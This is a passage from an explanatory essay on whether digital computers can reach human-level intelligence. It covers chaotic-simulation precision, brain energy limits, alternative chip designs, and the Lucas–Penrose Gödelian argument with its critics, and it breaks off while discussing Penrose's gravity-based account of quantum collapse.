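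The evidence comes from *A New Pathology in the Simulation of Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Boghosian, Coveney and Wang, 2019), which studies a simple chaotic system called the generalised Bernoulli map. The map multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by a constant, keeps only the part after the decimal point, and repeats. If the constant is 2 and we start from ⅓, we get ⅔, then 1⅓, which becomes ⅓ again, and so on for ever.

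A computer does something else. In binary, ⅓ is 0.010101…, and doubling moves the digits one place to the left. If the computer keeps six digits, it goes through these values:

0.010101 → 0.10101 → 0.0101 → 0.101 → 0.01 → 0.1 → 0

The computed value reaches 0 after about 23 steps with standard 32-bit numbers, or about 52 with 64-bit numbers, and then stays there. From almost any exact starting point, the true system covers the whole range evenly over time, so its long-run average is ½, while the computed average is 0.

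With other multipliers, the computer's answers look reasonable but can be wrong. When the multiplier was 4/3, some long-run averages were off by as much as 14 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic. When it was 3/2, every calculation ended in one of ten repeating loops, the longest of which had 11,050 steps. Boghosian and colleagues concluded that more digits would not solve the problem. Peter Coveney told Tufts Now (2019) that the behaviour of chaotic systems is "richer than any digital computer can capture".

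Coveney's later work suggests this is too strong. In *Periodic orbits in chaotic systems simulated at low precision*, Klöwer, Coveney and colleagues (2023) tested the same map and found that only even whole-number multipliers go wrong at every precision. With other multipliers, more digits helped, and 64-bit arithmetic came close to the exact averages. So did 32-bit arithmetic when the computer rounded up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely, because this kept moving the calculation out of repeating loops. With 16 bits, random rounding made the results for this map worse, because the calculation could land on 0 and get stuck. Highfield's essay still says that extra digits cannot cure the problem.

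Loops also matter less in bigger systems. Klöwer and colleagues simulated a toy model of the atmosphere using only 16-bit numbers. With four variables, the longest loop they found had 6,756 steps, and with nine it had about 33 billion. If the trend continues, a model with a million variables would take roughly 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps to repeat itself. A brain has far more than a million variables. Klöwer and colleagues caution that nobody knows how far such large simulations depart from the exact equations.

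The failure with a multiplier of 2 also comes from one way of storing numbers, and a program can avoid it. It can store ⅓ exactly as a fraction, or it can add a random binary digit to the end of the number at each step, so that the digits never run out and the long-run average is correct. A physical analogue device behaves much like the second program. If its voltage is accurate to seven bits, noise determines the result after seven doublings, so the device doesn't follow the exact mathematical path either.

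A brain simulation needs to produce the right kinds of behaviour with roughly the right probabilities, but it doesn't need to follow the brain's exact trajectory. Even the brain itself could not repeat that trajectory, because if we put it back into exactly the same state and let it run again, random events at the synapses would soon send it a different way. A French speaker might choose different words but would still speak French and be able to add, since lasting skills have to survive this noise. The chaos results are a good reason to check a simulation at several levels of precision, because it could get the probabilities wrong while looking fine. Human-level AI can be checked more directly, by giving the machine the work and seeing how well it does.

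Highfield is mainly concerned with consciousness, a subject he takes up from an exchange with the neuroscientist Anil Seth. Seth doubts that digital machines will ever be conscious, but in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026) he describes existing AI systems as "arguably already intelligent, at least in some ways".

### Twenty watts

The brain runs on about 20 watts, less than most laptops under load. There is a physical limit on how little energy computing can take, at least when it discards information. Landauer's principle, which Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020) applies to the brain, gives a minimum energy for erasing one bit:

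E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the minimum energy per erasure is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Twenty watts could therefore power at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Carlsmith based his upper limit from energy on this reasoning. He did not consider the argument conclusive, partly because a computation that erases nothing is not subject to this minimum, but he thought it unlikely that matching the brain would take more than this limit.

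Brains and chips both use far more energy than the physical minimum. Carlsmith cites an estimate that neurons and synapses use between 100,000 and 100 million times the minimum. At Colossus 2, one arithmetic operation takes about 8.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules, nearly 300 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. Each operation erases many bits, but even if it erased a thousand, the chips would still use almost 300,000 times the minimum. The physical limit therefore allows much better digital chips as well as analogue ones.

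How much more energy-efficient the brain is than digital hardware depends on which estimate of the brain's computing power is right. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, digital hardware needs about 40 times as much power to match it. At 10¹⁷ it needs about 4,000 times as much, and at 10¹³ it needs less than the brain. Even 4,000 times the brain's power might be affordable. A machine at that level would draw about 85 kilowatts and use about $75,000 of electricity a year at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, roughly the salary of a skilled worker in a rich country, though the chips would be an extra expense.

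### Neuromorphic, optical and thermodynamic chips

Brains store memories where they compute, whereas ordinary chips use much of their energy moving numbers between memory and processor. Many chips also do unnecessary arithmetic by multiplying zeros, which Carlsmith quotes the chip maker Cerebras as saying make up between half and nearly all of the numbers in a typical deep-learning calculation. Neuromorphic chips, many of which are digital, imitate the brain by putting memory next to the circuits that use it and by running a circuit only when a spike arrives.

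Analogue chips use physical processes to do arithmetic. The current through a resistor is the voltage multiplied by the conductance, and currents that meet in a wire add up, so a grid of resistors can do a neural network's multiplications and additions almost in a single step. Optical chips do something similar with beams of light. Thermodynamic chips use the jitter of electrons in a warm circuit to produce the random samples that some AI models need, which a digital chip has to calculate.

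These savings apply to only part of the work. If multiplication takes 80 per cent of a system's energy and an optical chip eliminated that use entirely, the total would fall by a factor of five. Converting results back into bits also takes energy, and small errors build up over a long analogue calculation. Neural networks tolerate low precision fairly well, so these problems may be manageable.

A more efficient analogue chip would not show that human-level AI needs analogue hardware. If a chip ran a large language model on a hundredth of the power, it would be a big commercial success, but a digital computer could still run the same model with a bigger electricity bill. Analogue hardware would be necessary in practice only if nobody could pay that bill. On Carlsmith's estimates, someone could, at least for running a trained system.

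### What could hold digital AI back?

Training might push digital hardware to its physical limits, because developers have relied on ever more computing to improve their models. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power has doubled every 10 months. Most of the growth in computing has therefore come from using more electricity, and the rest from better chips.

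Electricity looks like one of the first things to run short. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, as the largest site in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts. San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. If the largest site's capacity keeps doubling every 10 months, a single site will need 10 gigawatts before the end of 2029. Getting power quickly is already difficult. The builders of Colossus 2 put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because they expected faster approval there.

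Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity new chips add worldwide each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since. These figures do not show whether chips or electricity will run short first. More efficient hardware of any kind would ease either shortage.

Neither shortage would stop someone who knew how to make a human-level machine from running one. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). If we count only arithmetic, that is enough for 150,000 brains even at the top of Carlsmith's range. A shortage would slow the search for the right software and limit how many copies of it could run at once.

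Data could also be a limit if developers run out of good text and other training examples. Quantum or analogue hardware would not help much, since a computer of either kind that learned in the same way would need the same examples.

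## Does Gödel's theorem show that human mathematicians are not computers?

Better chips would not help if mathematicians do something that no program can do. Penrose argues that they do, based on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Nobody in the debate disputes the theorem, but most philosophers and logicians are unconvinced by Penrose's argument. They agree less about what is wrong with it, according to *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (Cheng, 2019).

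### Programs and formal systems

A formal system consists of axioms, which are its starting statements, and rules for deriving further statements. A proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a computer can check it. The standard example of a formal system is Peano arithmetic. Its axioms describe the addition and multiplication of whole numbers and include the principle of induction: if 0 has some property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then all whole numbers have it.

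For every formal system, there is a program that eventually prints all its theorems. The program goes through all possible strings of symbols, shortest first, and prints the last line of each one that is a correct proof. Conversely, for any program that prints statements, there is a formal system whose theorems are those statements and their logical consequences. So if a computer could produce all the mathematics that people can, the theorems of some formal system F would include that mathematics.

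A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite, and sound if it proves only true statements. A sound system must be consistent, since a statement and its opposite cannot both be true.

### Gödel's two theorems

Penrose often presents Gödel's result in terms of programs that never stop. Suppose we number all the programs that take one whole number as input. We also have a program A that takes two numbers, q and n. If A stops, we take this as proof that program q runs forever on input n. Suppose A is sound, meaning it never stops when program q would stop on input n.

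When A is given the same number n twice, its behaviour depends only on n, so A used in this way is one of the programs on our list, say program k. Program k running on input k is then the same computation as A running on (k, k). If this computation stopped, A would have wrongly certified that it never stops. A is sound, so the computation must run for ever. A will never certify this, although we have just worked it out.

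Gödel's own version concerns a formal system F. He coded statements and proofs as numbers, which turns "this is a proof of that statement" into a claim about arithmetic. He then constructed a statement G(F), now called the Gödel sentence of F, that is true exactly when F does not prove it. If F proved G(F), F could also prove that such a proof exists, and therefore prove the negation of G(F), which would make F inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G(F), and G(F) is true. This is the part of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem that matters for Penrose, and it applies to every consistent formal system that contains basic arithmetic.

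The second incompleteness theorem is that such a system cannot prove its own consistency. The reasoning in the last paragraph is simple enough to carry out within F, so F can prove "if F is consistent, then G(F) is true". If F could also prove that F is consistent, it could prove G(F), which it cannot.

A stronger system can often prove statements that a weaker one can't. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, but second-order arithmetic, which also deals with sets of numbers, can prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Second-order arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, but third-order arithmetic can prove it, and so on. Mathematicians seem able to keep moving to stronger systems, which is why many people have thought that Gödel's theorems show something special about the human mind.

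### What Gödel concluded

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel himself concluded more cautiously that either the human mind surpasses every machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that no humanly conceivable proof could solve. He called this disjunction a "mathematically established fact".

The philosopher Peter Koellner sets out the reasoning in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018). He considers everything that an idealised mathematician could prove, with unlimited time and no slips. If all of it is true, and some formal system F proves exactly the same statements, then F is sound, so G(F) is true but F cannot prove it. The mathematician therefore can't prove G(F) either, and can't prove its negation, which is false. So if a machine can match the idealised mathematician, humans can never prove or disprove some mathematical statements.

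Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that people can in principle solve every mathematical problem. But he didn't think he could prove it. He accepted that a program might produce exactly our mathematics, as long as we could never know with mathematical certainty that everything it produced was correct. The limits of such a program would not prevent human-level AI, because people couldn't solve the problems it couldn't solve.

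### Lucas's argument

The philosopher John Lucas tried in 1961 to prove that the mind surpasses every machine. Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and gave a more careful version in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In outline, it runs:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all our mathematical reasoning.
2. We can see that F is sound.
3. We can therefore see that F is consistent, and so that G(F) is true.
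4. F cannot prove G(F).
5. So we can establish something that F cannot, and F does not capture our reasoning after all.

Gödel's theorems support every step of the argument except the claim that we can see that F is sound. Without that claim, we can establish only that G(F) is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that too.

People certainly can't tell of every system whether it is consistent. Suppose we add Goldbach's conjecture to Peano arithmetic as a new axiom. If the conjecture is false, some even number is a counterexample, and this can be proved in Peano arithmetic by checking the number, so the new system is inconsistent. If the conjecture is true, all the axioms are true and the system is consistent. So to know whether the system is consistent, we would need to know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. Koellner makes the same point with the Riemann hypothesis. He adds that anyone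 who could tell of every system whether it is consistent could also solve the halting problem. No computer can do that, so anyone who assumes that people have this ability has already assumed that they are not computers.

In the careful version of his argument, Penrose avoids this mistake and concludes only that mathematicians do not rely on an algorithm that they can know to be sound. Chalmers accepts this, and Gödel said essentially the same thing. The dispute is about whether our reasoning could follow a sound algorithm that we cannot know to be sound.

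### Could we recognise our own algorithm?

Penrose thinks that if a system captured our reasoning, we could see that it was sound. He argues that we would see that its axioms were true and its rules of inference valid, because it is hard to believe that mathematicians rely on rules they would find fundamentally dubious.

This assumes that F looks like a textbook of logic. Chalmers points out that F might instead simulate an entire brain, taking in a statement and outputting "yes" or "no". A logician could rewrite the simulation as axioms and rules, but a single rule might be as complicated as the whole simulation. We could not tell by inspecting such a rule that it always led to the truth, just as we could not tell by inspecting a mathematician's neurons that the mathematician was always right.

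Neuroscientists might discover F by scanning brains, but they would then be using evidence from outside F. F combined with that evidence could establish what F alone cannot, without contradiction. Penrose's argument needs mathematicians to work out by pure reasoning that F is sound, and introspection does not even tell them which system they are.

Penrose (1996), in his reply to the reviewers of *Shadows of the Mind*, calls an unrecognisable algorithm of this kind logically possible but far-fetched. It would have to handle questions that go beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and our ancestors' survival never depended on those. He finds it more plausible that natural selection favoured a general quality of understanding, which turned out to work for set theory as well. He may be right, but this general understanding could still be computable. We also learn to read and play chess with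 abilities that evolved for other purposes.

Penrose's other reply concerns artificial minds. He argues that even if nobody could understand a mathematical robot's finished program, its makers would know the procedure they had used to train it. We could therefore write down a formal system that covers everything such robots would ever assert with full confidence. But knowing how a program was made doesn't show that it is always right. Engineers know a neural network's training procedure completely and still have to test whether its answers are correct. To close this gap, Penrose has to assume that the robots are certain of their own soundness, as he does in a later argument.

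### A machine that cannot know which machine it is

Logicians have proved that, on some natural assumptions, a mind could be a machine without being able to tell which one. The result comes from William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson, and Koellner uses it against Lucas and Penrose. It concerns a formal system with rules for arithmetic, truth and what an ideal mathematician can know. The ideal mathematician knows every truth of pure logic, draws every consequence of what they know, knows only true things, and knows what they know. Reinhardt and Carlson considered three claims:

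| Claim | Compatible with these assumptions? |
|---|---|
| Some machine proves exactly what the ideal mathematician can prove | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| The ideal mathematician knows that some such machine exists | Yes (Carlson) |
| There is a particular machine that the ideal mathematician knows to be the one | No (Reinhardt) |

The last two claims are easy to confuse. A person can know that somebody holds the winning lottery ticket without knowing who. In the same way, an ideal mathematician could know that they were a machine but could never know with mathematical certainty which machine they were.

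So nobody can prove from these assumptions alone that the mind is not a machine. Koellner deliberately made them generous to Penrose. They assume that a mathematician knows every truth of logic, which no real mathematician does, and many of those truths are too long to write down. He thinks the assumptions include everything Lucas and the early Penrose relied on.

### Mistakes

One can also resist Lucas's argument by denying that human reasoning is sound. Turing pointed out in 1947 that the theorems about the limits of machines apply only to machines that never make mistakes, and he thought it unfair to expect this of an intelligent machine. Aaronson similarly replies to Penrose that people make mistakes in mathematics, so a fair comparison has to let computers make them too.

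Good mathematicians have made serious mistakes, even about consistency. Gottlob Frege spent years building a foundation for arithmetic that turned out to be inconsistent. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem that other mathematicians accepted for some time before anyone found the error.

Penrose answers that such errors can be corrected. He is interested in what people can perceive in principle, after enough checking, and he thinks that calling mathematical reasoning fundamentally unsound attacks the basis of all science. If the computer model of the mind could be defended only by appealing to occasional errors, something would also have to prevent any program from removing them.

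Chalmers is willing to grant that we have a sound underlying ability. He doesn't want the defence of AI to depend on our making errors, because that would imply that no sound program could match our ability in arithmetic, which he finds implausible.

But programs can also correct themselves, which weakens Penrose's appeal to correction. Suppose a program is meant to determine whether a computation ever stops. It immediately answers "never", then runs the computation and changes its answer if the computation stops. The program makes countless mistakes, but it eventually corrects them all. Turing's proof does not rule it out, because the program does not indicate when its answer is final. If human mathematics is whatever survives unlimited correction, Gödel's original theorems don't directly limit a machine that can also revise its answers. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems*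 (2022) extends Gödel's theorems to systems that can make such revisions. It concludes that if human knowledge is computable in this looser sense and converges on the truth, there is still an absolute limit to what human reason can establish.

The idealisation also weakens the connection with AI. Human-level AI has to match real mathematicians, who get tired, die and publish mistakes. Penrose accepts that it may not seem unreasonable for real mathematicians to be computers even if the ideal they strive for is non-computable, but he asks how they would then get close to that ideal. A computable process can get close to something non-computable. For example, programmers can keep writing programs that solve more cases of the halting problem, although no program can solve all of them.

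The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that a person produces only a finite amount of speech and writing in a lifetime, so some program could reproduce all of it. Penrose replied that a program with a stored answer for every possible conversation would need exponentially more storage than a person has. Whoever wrote the answers would also need to understand the mathematics. This is a good argument against a program that only looks up answers, but it doesn't apply to a program that computes them.

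### Feferman's review

The logician Solomon Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, found a series of technical mistakes in *Shadows of the Mind*, most of them about the difference between consistency and stronger properties.

One of Penrose's mistakes concerns the construction of ever stronger systems. He wrote that a consistent system stays consistent when we add its Gödel sentence as an axiom. Feferman gives a counterexample, which is Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". This system is consistent because Peano arithmetic cannot disprove the new axiom. But adding the true statement that the system is consistent produces a contradiction, because it implies that Peano arithmetic is consistent too, which the false axiom denies. To extend a system this way safely, a mathematician has to know more about it than that it is consistent.

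Feferman didn't think that these mistakes undermined Penrose's case, and Penrose accepted the corrections. Feferman's main objection was that the argument didn't persuade him, even though he already found its conclusion attractive. He thought it extremely implausible that the mind works like a computer, since mathematicians find proofs by insight and experience and don't mechanically list every possible proof. This is an observation about how mathematicians work, and Feferman thought Gödel's theorem added nothing to it. But a program could also search for proofs in a cleverer way than listing them all.

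Penrose suspected that many critics simply assumed that the mind is a computer and that his argument must therefore contain a mistake. This can't be true of Feferman. It might be true of the logician Martin Davis, who was convinced that human brains cannot surpass incompleteness, but *Martin Davis* (2025), an overview of his work, also describes his objections to Penrose as clear and technical.

### The "I am F" argument

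*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a newer argument, which most of its reviewers missed. It is meant to work even if nobody can tell that F is sound by looking at it. Here "I am F" is short for "F captures every method of mathematical proof that people could in principle use". As Penrose restates the argument, a mathematician who comes across F could reason as follows:

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound.
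3. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "I am F". We are supposing that this axiom is true, so F′ is sound as well.
4. The Gödel sentence G(F′) is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it.
5. But I have just derived G(F′) from the supposition that I am F. F has all my methods and F′ has the supposition as an axiom, so F′ can derive G(F′) too.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

The reasoning doesn't depend on what F is, so it would apply to every formal system. If it worked, nobody could discover by experiment that human mathematics follows a particular program, because mathematicians could then prove that it doesn't.

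Penrose illustrates this with a dialogue between an engineer and a brilliant mathematical robot. The robot knows exactly how its makers trained it and is certain of its mathematical conclusions. It follows the argument and deduces that it can't have come from that training. It decides that God must have put a divine algorithm into it through the random parts of the process, and goes mad. Penrose argues that such a robot could never exist, but the robot may instead have been wrong to be so certain of its conclusions.

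### Can anyone be certain of their own consistency?

Chalmers thinks the "I am F" argument is far better than Lucas's, but that it rejects the wrong assumption to avoid the contradiction. Following a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, another reviewer, he shows that being completely certain that one is consistent leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not one is a computer.

Consider any reasoner that knows basic arithmetic. It could be a person, a program or something no program could imitate. Write B(X) for "the reasoner believes X", where believing means accepting with complete certainty. Chalmers makes four assumptions:

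- If the reasoner can establish X, it can also establish B(X).
- The reasoner knows that it draws conclusions: if it believes X and believes that X implies Y, it believes Y.
- The reasoner knows that if it believes X, it also believes that it believes X.
- The reasoner is certain that it does not believe any contradiction.

Gödel's coding method gives us a sentence G that is true exactly when the reasoner does not believe G. The reasoner knows enough arithmetic to establish this about G. It can then argue:

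1. If I believed G, I would also believe that I believed it. But I know what G amounts to, so I would believe that I did *not* believe it. I would therefore believe a contradiction.
2. I am certain that I believe no contradiction, so I do not believe G.
3. But G is true exactly when I do not believe it, so G is true.
4. I have now established G, so I believe it.

The second and fourth conclusions contradict each other. The derivation never assumes that a program can produce the reasoner's beliefs, so the contradiction also arises for non-computable reasoners. Chalmers concludes that the last of the four assumptions is false. We may well be sound, but we can't be unassailably certain of it. The "I am F" argument relies on this certainty when it moves from "I am F" to "F is sound", so its final contradiction gives us no reason to reject "I am F".

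McCullough's example shows that people have blind spots of the same kind as machines: "This sentence is not an unassailable belief of Roger Penrose." If Penrose held it as an unassailable belief, it would be false. So if his unassailable beliefs are all true, this isn't one of them, and the sentence is true. Everyone else can say so with confidence, but Penrose can't be certain of it without being wrong. Penrose calls such sentences a travesty of his argument, which is about methods that all mathematicians share, not one person's beliefs. But the same construction works for the whole community of mathematicians. McCullough concluded, in a passage quoted in PlanetMath's *Penrose's second Gödelian argument*, that either the human mind is beyond all mathematics or we can't be sure that it is consistent.

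Giving up this certainty would not bring down science, though Penrose fears it would. Mathematicians can still have excellent reasons to trust their methods, including centuries of successful use, even if they can't prove mathematically that those methods are trustworthy.

### Does Penrose's reply work?

Penrose replies that a reasoner can be certain of its own soundness if it makes claims only about a limited class of statements. He chooses P-sentences, his term for statements that a particular computation never stops. Goldbach's conjecture is one, since it amounts to the claim that a search for a counterexample never stops. G(F) is another, because it amounts to the claim that a search through all the proofs in F never finds a proof of G(F).

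Suppose a being somehow knew the truth about every P-sentence and made no other pronouncements. It could privately reflect on anything, including the fact that all its pronouncements are true, without contradiction. Chalmers could derive a contradiction only if the being had to pronounce on the sentence G, which is true exactly when the being does not assert it. But G is not a P-sentence, because no computation can produce the being's assertions, so the being never has to pronounce on it.

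This shows that a reasoner can trust itself in a limited way without contradiction, and Chalmers's derivation doesn't rule out such a reasoner. However, Penrose stipulates that it has non-computable knowledge, so the example shows that a non-computable mind of this kind is logically possible, but not that people have one.

The restriction that lets Penrose avoid the contradiction also excludes statements that his "I am F" argument needs. In *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, the philosopher Johannes Stern reconstructs the argument line by line and finds that two of its steps fail if the principles behind them apply only to statements of arithmetic, a class that includes all the P-sentences. The first is the step from "F is sound" to "F′ is sound". It fails because F′ has the extra axiom "I am F", which is a claim about what people can prove, not a statement of arithmetic. The second is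 the step where the mathematician claims to have established that if they are F, then G(F′) is true. It fails because this conditional also mentions what people can prove.

### Formal versions of the argument

Without the restriction, the argument relies on principles that contradict each other. Stern identifies two. One is that whatever people can prove is true. The other is that once we have proved something, we can also prove that it is humanly provable. John Myhill and Richard Montague had shown decades earlier that these principles lead to a contradiction in any system with basic arithmetic if they apply without restriction to statements about provability itself. Stern notes that the philosopher Stewart Shapiro also pointed out in 2003 that Penrose's principles are inconsistent. The contradiction resembles the liar paradox, the puzzle of whether "this sentence is false" is true. Since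 anything follows from contradictory principles, deriving from them that the mind is not a machine doesn't show that this is true.

One might still hope to repair the argument with a better theory of truth. Gödel expected that solving such paradoxes would lead to a clear proof that the mind is not a machine. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), Koellner tests this hope with a consistent system called DTK, which has rules for truth and for what an ideal mathematician can know. DTK separates determinate sentences, which are definitely true or false, from sentences like the liar. Every statement of arithmetic is determinate. In DTK, a proof of a sentence gives knowledge of it only if the sentence is also provably determinate.

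In DTK, Gödel's disjunction is provable but Penrose's argument is invalid. Koellner proves that DTK can neither prove nor refute either half of the disjunction. This holds even when he strengthens the rules about human knowledge, and he gives reasons to think that no plausible change to the theory of truth would settle either half.

Antonella Corradini and Sergio Galvan defend part of Penrose's argument in *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* (2021). According to Koellner, two of the argument's steps apply the rules for truth and knowledge to sentences that are not determinate. Corradini and Galvan interpret these sentences as only about arithmetic, which makes the steps legitimate. Their conclusion is weaker than Penrose's. If some formal system could derive every arithmetical truth that people can know, people could still know at least one truth outside arithmetic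 that the system could not derive.

In a follow-up, Corradini and Galvan (2024), in *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*, prove that for any formal system, at least one of the following holds:

- People can know something outside pure arithmetic that the system cannot derive.
- People can know some statement of arithmetic that the system cannot derive.
- The system can derive some statement of arithmetic that people cannot know.

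They take this to show that the mind must differ from any machine, but they stress that this difference doesn't make the mind superior. A machine might surpass people in mathematics, though people could then never know that it was consistent. This would do little to help Penrose's argument, because a machine that could do all the arithmetic that people can, and more, would count as at least human-level in that field even if it couldn't reach one truth about human knowledge.

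Stern constructs a different argument that does prove, in one consistent theory of truth, that no formal system matches what people can prove. He then explains why nobody should believe it. Ordinary logic proves "L or not L" for every sentence L, but this theory does not count "L or not L" as true when L is the liar sentence. Every system that uses ordinary logic therefore proves something that the theory does not count as true. The argument assumes that people prove only truths, so no such system can match what they prove. This proof depends on how the theory treats the liar sentence and has nothing to do with mathematical insight.

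### Replies from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still discuss the argument. Campero and colleagues include it in their list of objections to digital consciousness. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) uses related ideas to study the limits of AI systems that are both accurate and trusted, but it explicitly does not aim to show that people can reason in ways that no AI can.

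In the most ambitious recent reply, *Provability of Consistency* (2026), the logician Sergei Artemov argues that Peano arithmetic can verify its own consistency if we understand consistency as the mathematician David Hilbert originally did. Hilbert wanted to show that no actual, finite proof ends in a contradiction such as 0 = 1.

Artemov describes a program that does this for one proof at a time. Given any proof in Peano arithmetic, the program measures how complicated its statements are. It then constructs a definition of truth that works for statements up to that complexity, and shows that every line of the proof is true by this definition. Since 0 = 1 is not true, the proof can't end with it. No single definition of truth within Peano arithmetic covers all its statements, so the program needs a different one for each level of complexity. But Peano arithmetic can prove that the program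 always succeeds.

This doesn't contradict Gödel, because Peano arithmetic still cannot prove the single general statement "no proof ends in 0 = 1". Artemov argues that the formal version of this statement is stronger than real consistency, because its "for all numbers" also covers non-standard numbers. These are extra, infinitely large numbers that the axioms can't exclude and that don't correspond to any real proof.

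A useless program can pass the same formal test. Artemov describes one that checks whether the given proof ends in 0 = 1 and, if it does, uses that contradiction to derive whatever it needs. Peano arithmetic can prove that this program always succeeds, but the program gives no reason to believe in consistency. Artemov therefore also requires an ordinary mathematical argument that makes sense on its own. A follower of Penrose might say that telling a real argument from a trick takes human understanding. Artemov answers that logicians already need the same kind of judgement to decide which formula properly expresses consistency in Gödel's theorem.

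Artemov says that his result undercuts the Lucas–Penrose argument because it shows that a machine can establish its own consistency. That does undercut the popular version, in which people can vouch for their own consistency and machines can't. But Penrose's argument needs only a true P-sentence that F can't prove, and G(F) is still one. The older objection is better, that people can't establish G(F) either unless they know that F is consistent.

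### What remains open

Under Gödel's disjunction, there are mathematical problems that people can never solve, or the idealised human mind surpasses every machine, or both. Nobody has proved either half. It is unclear whether "everything an idealised mathematician could prove" means anything definite. Koellner doubts it, and logicians disagree about what rules such a notion should obey. The philosopher George Boolos, whom Feferman quotes, warned that it isn't obvious what it means to say that somebody's mind is a Turing machine.

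Penrose recalls that his views were close to what we now call strong AI until he attended a logic course as a graduate student in Cambridge in 1952–53. There he learned that whenever we trust a system of rules, Gödel's theorem lets us go beyond it. This persuaded him, before any of the later arguments, that understanding is not computation. He still regards this simple thought as the real reason to reject the computer model of the mind. He finds it hard to believe that mathematicians, who seem to understand what they are doing, are following rules they could never fathom.

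That is a judgement about what is plausible, and many thoughtful people share it. A valid proof would have forced us to look for something non-computable in physics, as Penrose went on to do, but we have to weigh this judgement against other evidence, including how well computers do mathematics.

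## Why did Penrose turn to gravity, and what have experiments found?

Penrose takes Gödel's theorem to show that mathematicians do something no program can do. Their brains are physical, so he concludes that some physical process must be non-computable. Known physics doesn't obviously contain one. Apart from special mathematical cases like the one Pour-El and Richards found, a digital computer can approximate solutions to the standard equations of physics as closely as we like, using random bits to simulate chance events. Penrose therefore looked for a gap in known physics and found one in how quantum superpositions end, which he thinks gravity causes.

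### From mathematics to physics

If all the physics in a mathematician's brain were computable, a program that simulated the brain could do mathematics as well as the mathematician. So if no program can do that, some of the brain's physics is not computable.

Maudlin (1995), in *Between The Motion And The Act*, objects that Gödel's theorem is too weak a starting point for Penrose's argument. Like Chalmers, he accepts that mathematicians don't rely on an algorithm they can know to be sound, but he points out that a mathematician could never prove the soundness of a program that simulated their whole brain. His concession therefore doesn't rule out such a program.

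He thinks Penrose confuses performing a computation with doing something that a computer can simulate. The planets perform no computations as they orbit the Sun, but a computer can simulate their orbits. Likewise, mathematicians might understand mathematics without following rules for manipulating symbols, and a computer might still be able to simulate their brains.

Even if the brain uses non-computable physics, that would not show that human-level AI needs it too. Maudlin imagines a super-mathematician who checks every whole number and finds that each is the sum of four squares. A Turing machine cannot complete infinitely many checks, but it can reach the same answer in other ways, such as by finding a proof.

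Penrose told his reviewers in 1996 that he also had strong reasons from physics to expect a revolution in quantum theory. Those reasons don't depend on Gödel, so we can judge them separately.

### The measurement problem

Quantum theory has two rules for how a system changes. Between measurements, the system's amplitudes change smoothly and deterministically, according to Schrödinger's equation. When someone measures the system, it jumps at random to one of the superposed states. Physicists call this jump the collapse of the quantum state.

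But a measuring device consists of atoms, which should obey Schrödinger's equation too, and this creates the measurement problem. Suppose an atom is in a superposition of two places, and a pointer swings left if the atom is in one place and right if it is in the other. The equation predicts that the pointer ends up in a superposition of left and right, but we only ever see it in one position. The collapse rule gives the right probabilities, but it doesn't specify which physical processes count as measurements or why they should be special.

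Some physicists accept the superposition. In the many-worlds interpretation, both results happen, and the observer ends up in a superposition too. According to Aaronson, Penrose agrees that current quantum theory implies many worlds, but finds this so absurd that he concludes the theory must change. He thinks collapse is a real physical process that happens without any observer, and calls it objective reduction.

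Others had already proposed theories of this kind. In 1986 GianCarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber suggested that particles collapse at random, very rarely in microscopic things and often in visible ones. Penrose found their scheme interesting but somewhat ad hoc, because its numbers had no connection with the rest of physics, and he wanted to derive them from gravity.

### Why gravity?

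Most physicists who want to unite quantum theory with gravity keep quantum theory as it is and try to change general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, to fit it. Penrose thinks quantum theory has to change as well. When Aaronson doubted that the brain was sensitive to quantum gravity, Penrose replied that "gravitized quantum mechanics" was a much better phrase. In *On the Gravitization of Quantum Mechanics 1* (2014), Penrose argued that the case for gravitizing quantum mechanics is at least as strong as the case for quantizing gravity.

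Penrose's argument starts from Einstein's equivalence principle, which states that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. Gravity seems to vanish inside a freely falling lift, for example. Howl, Penrose and Fuentes (2018), in *Exploring the unification of quantum theory and general relativity*, point out that a physicist can therefore describe a quantum experiment on a table in two ways. The Newtonian way is to add the Earth's pull to Schrödinger's equation. The Einsteinian way is to use the coordinates of someone in free fall, for whom there is no pull.

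The two descriptions differ only by a phase, a factor of size 1 that multiplies the amplitudes and leaves every probability the same. But this phase contains a term that grows with the cube of time, which affects what counts as empty space in quantum field theory. The difference causes no problem if the physicist uses one description throughout. A 1975 experiment confirmed that quantum theory and the equivalence principle agree in this situation.

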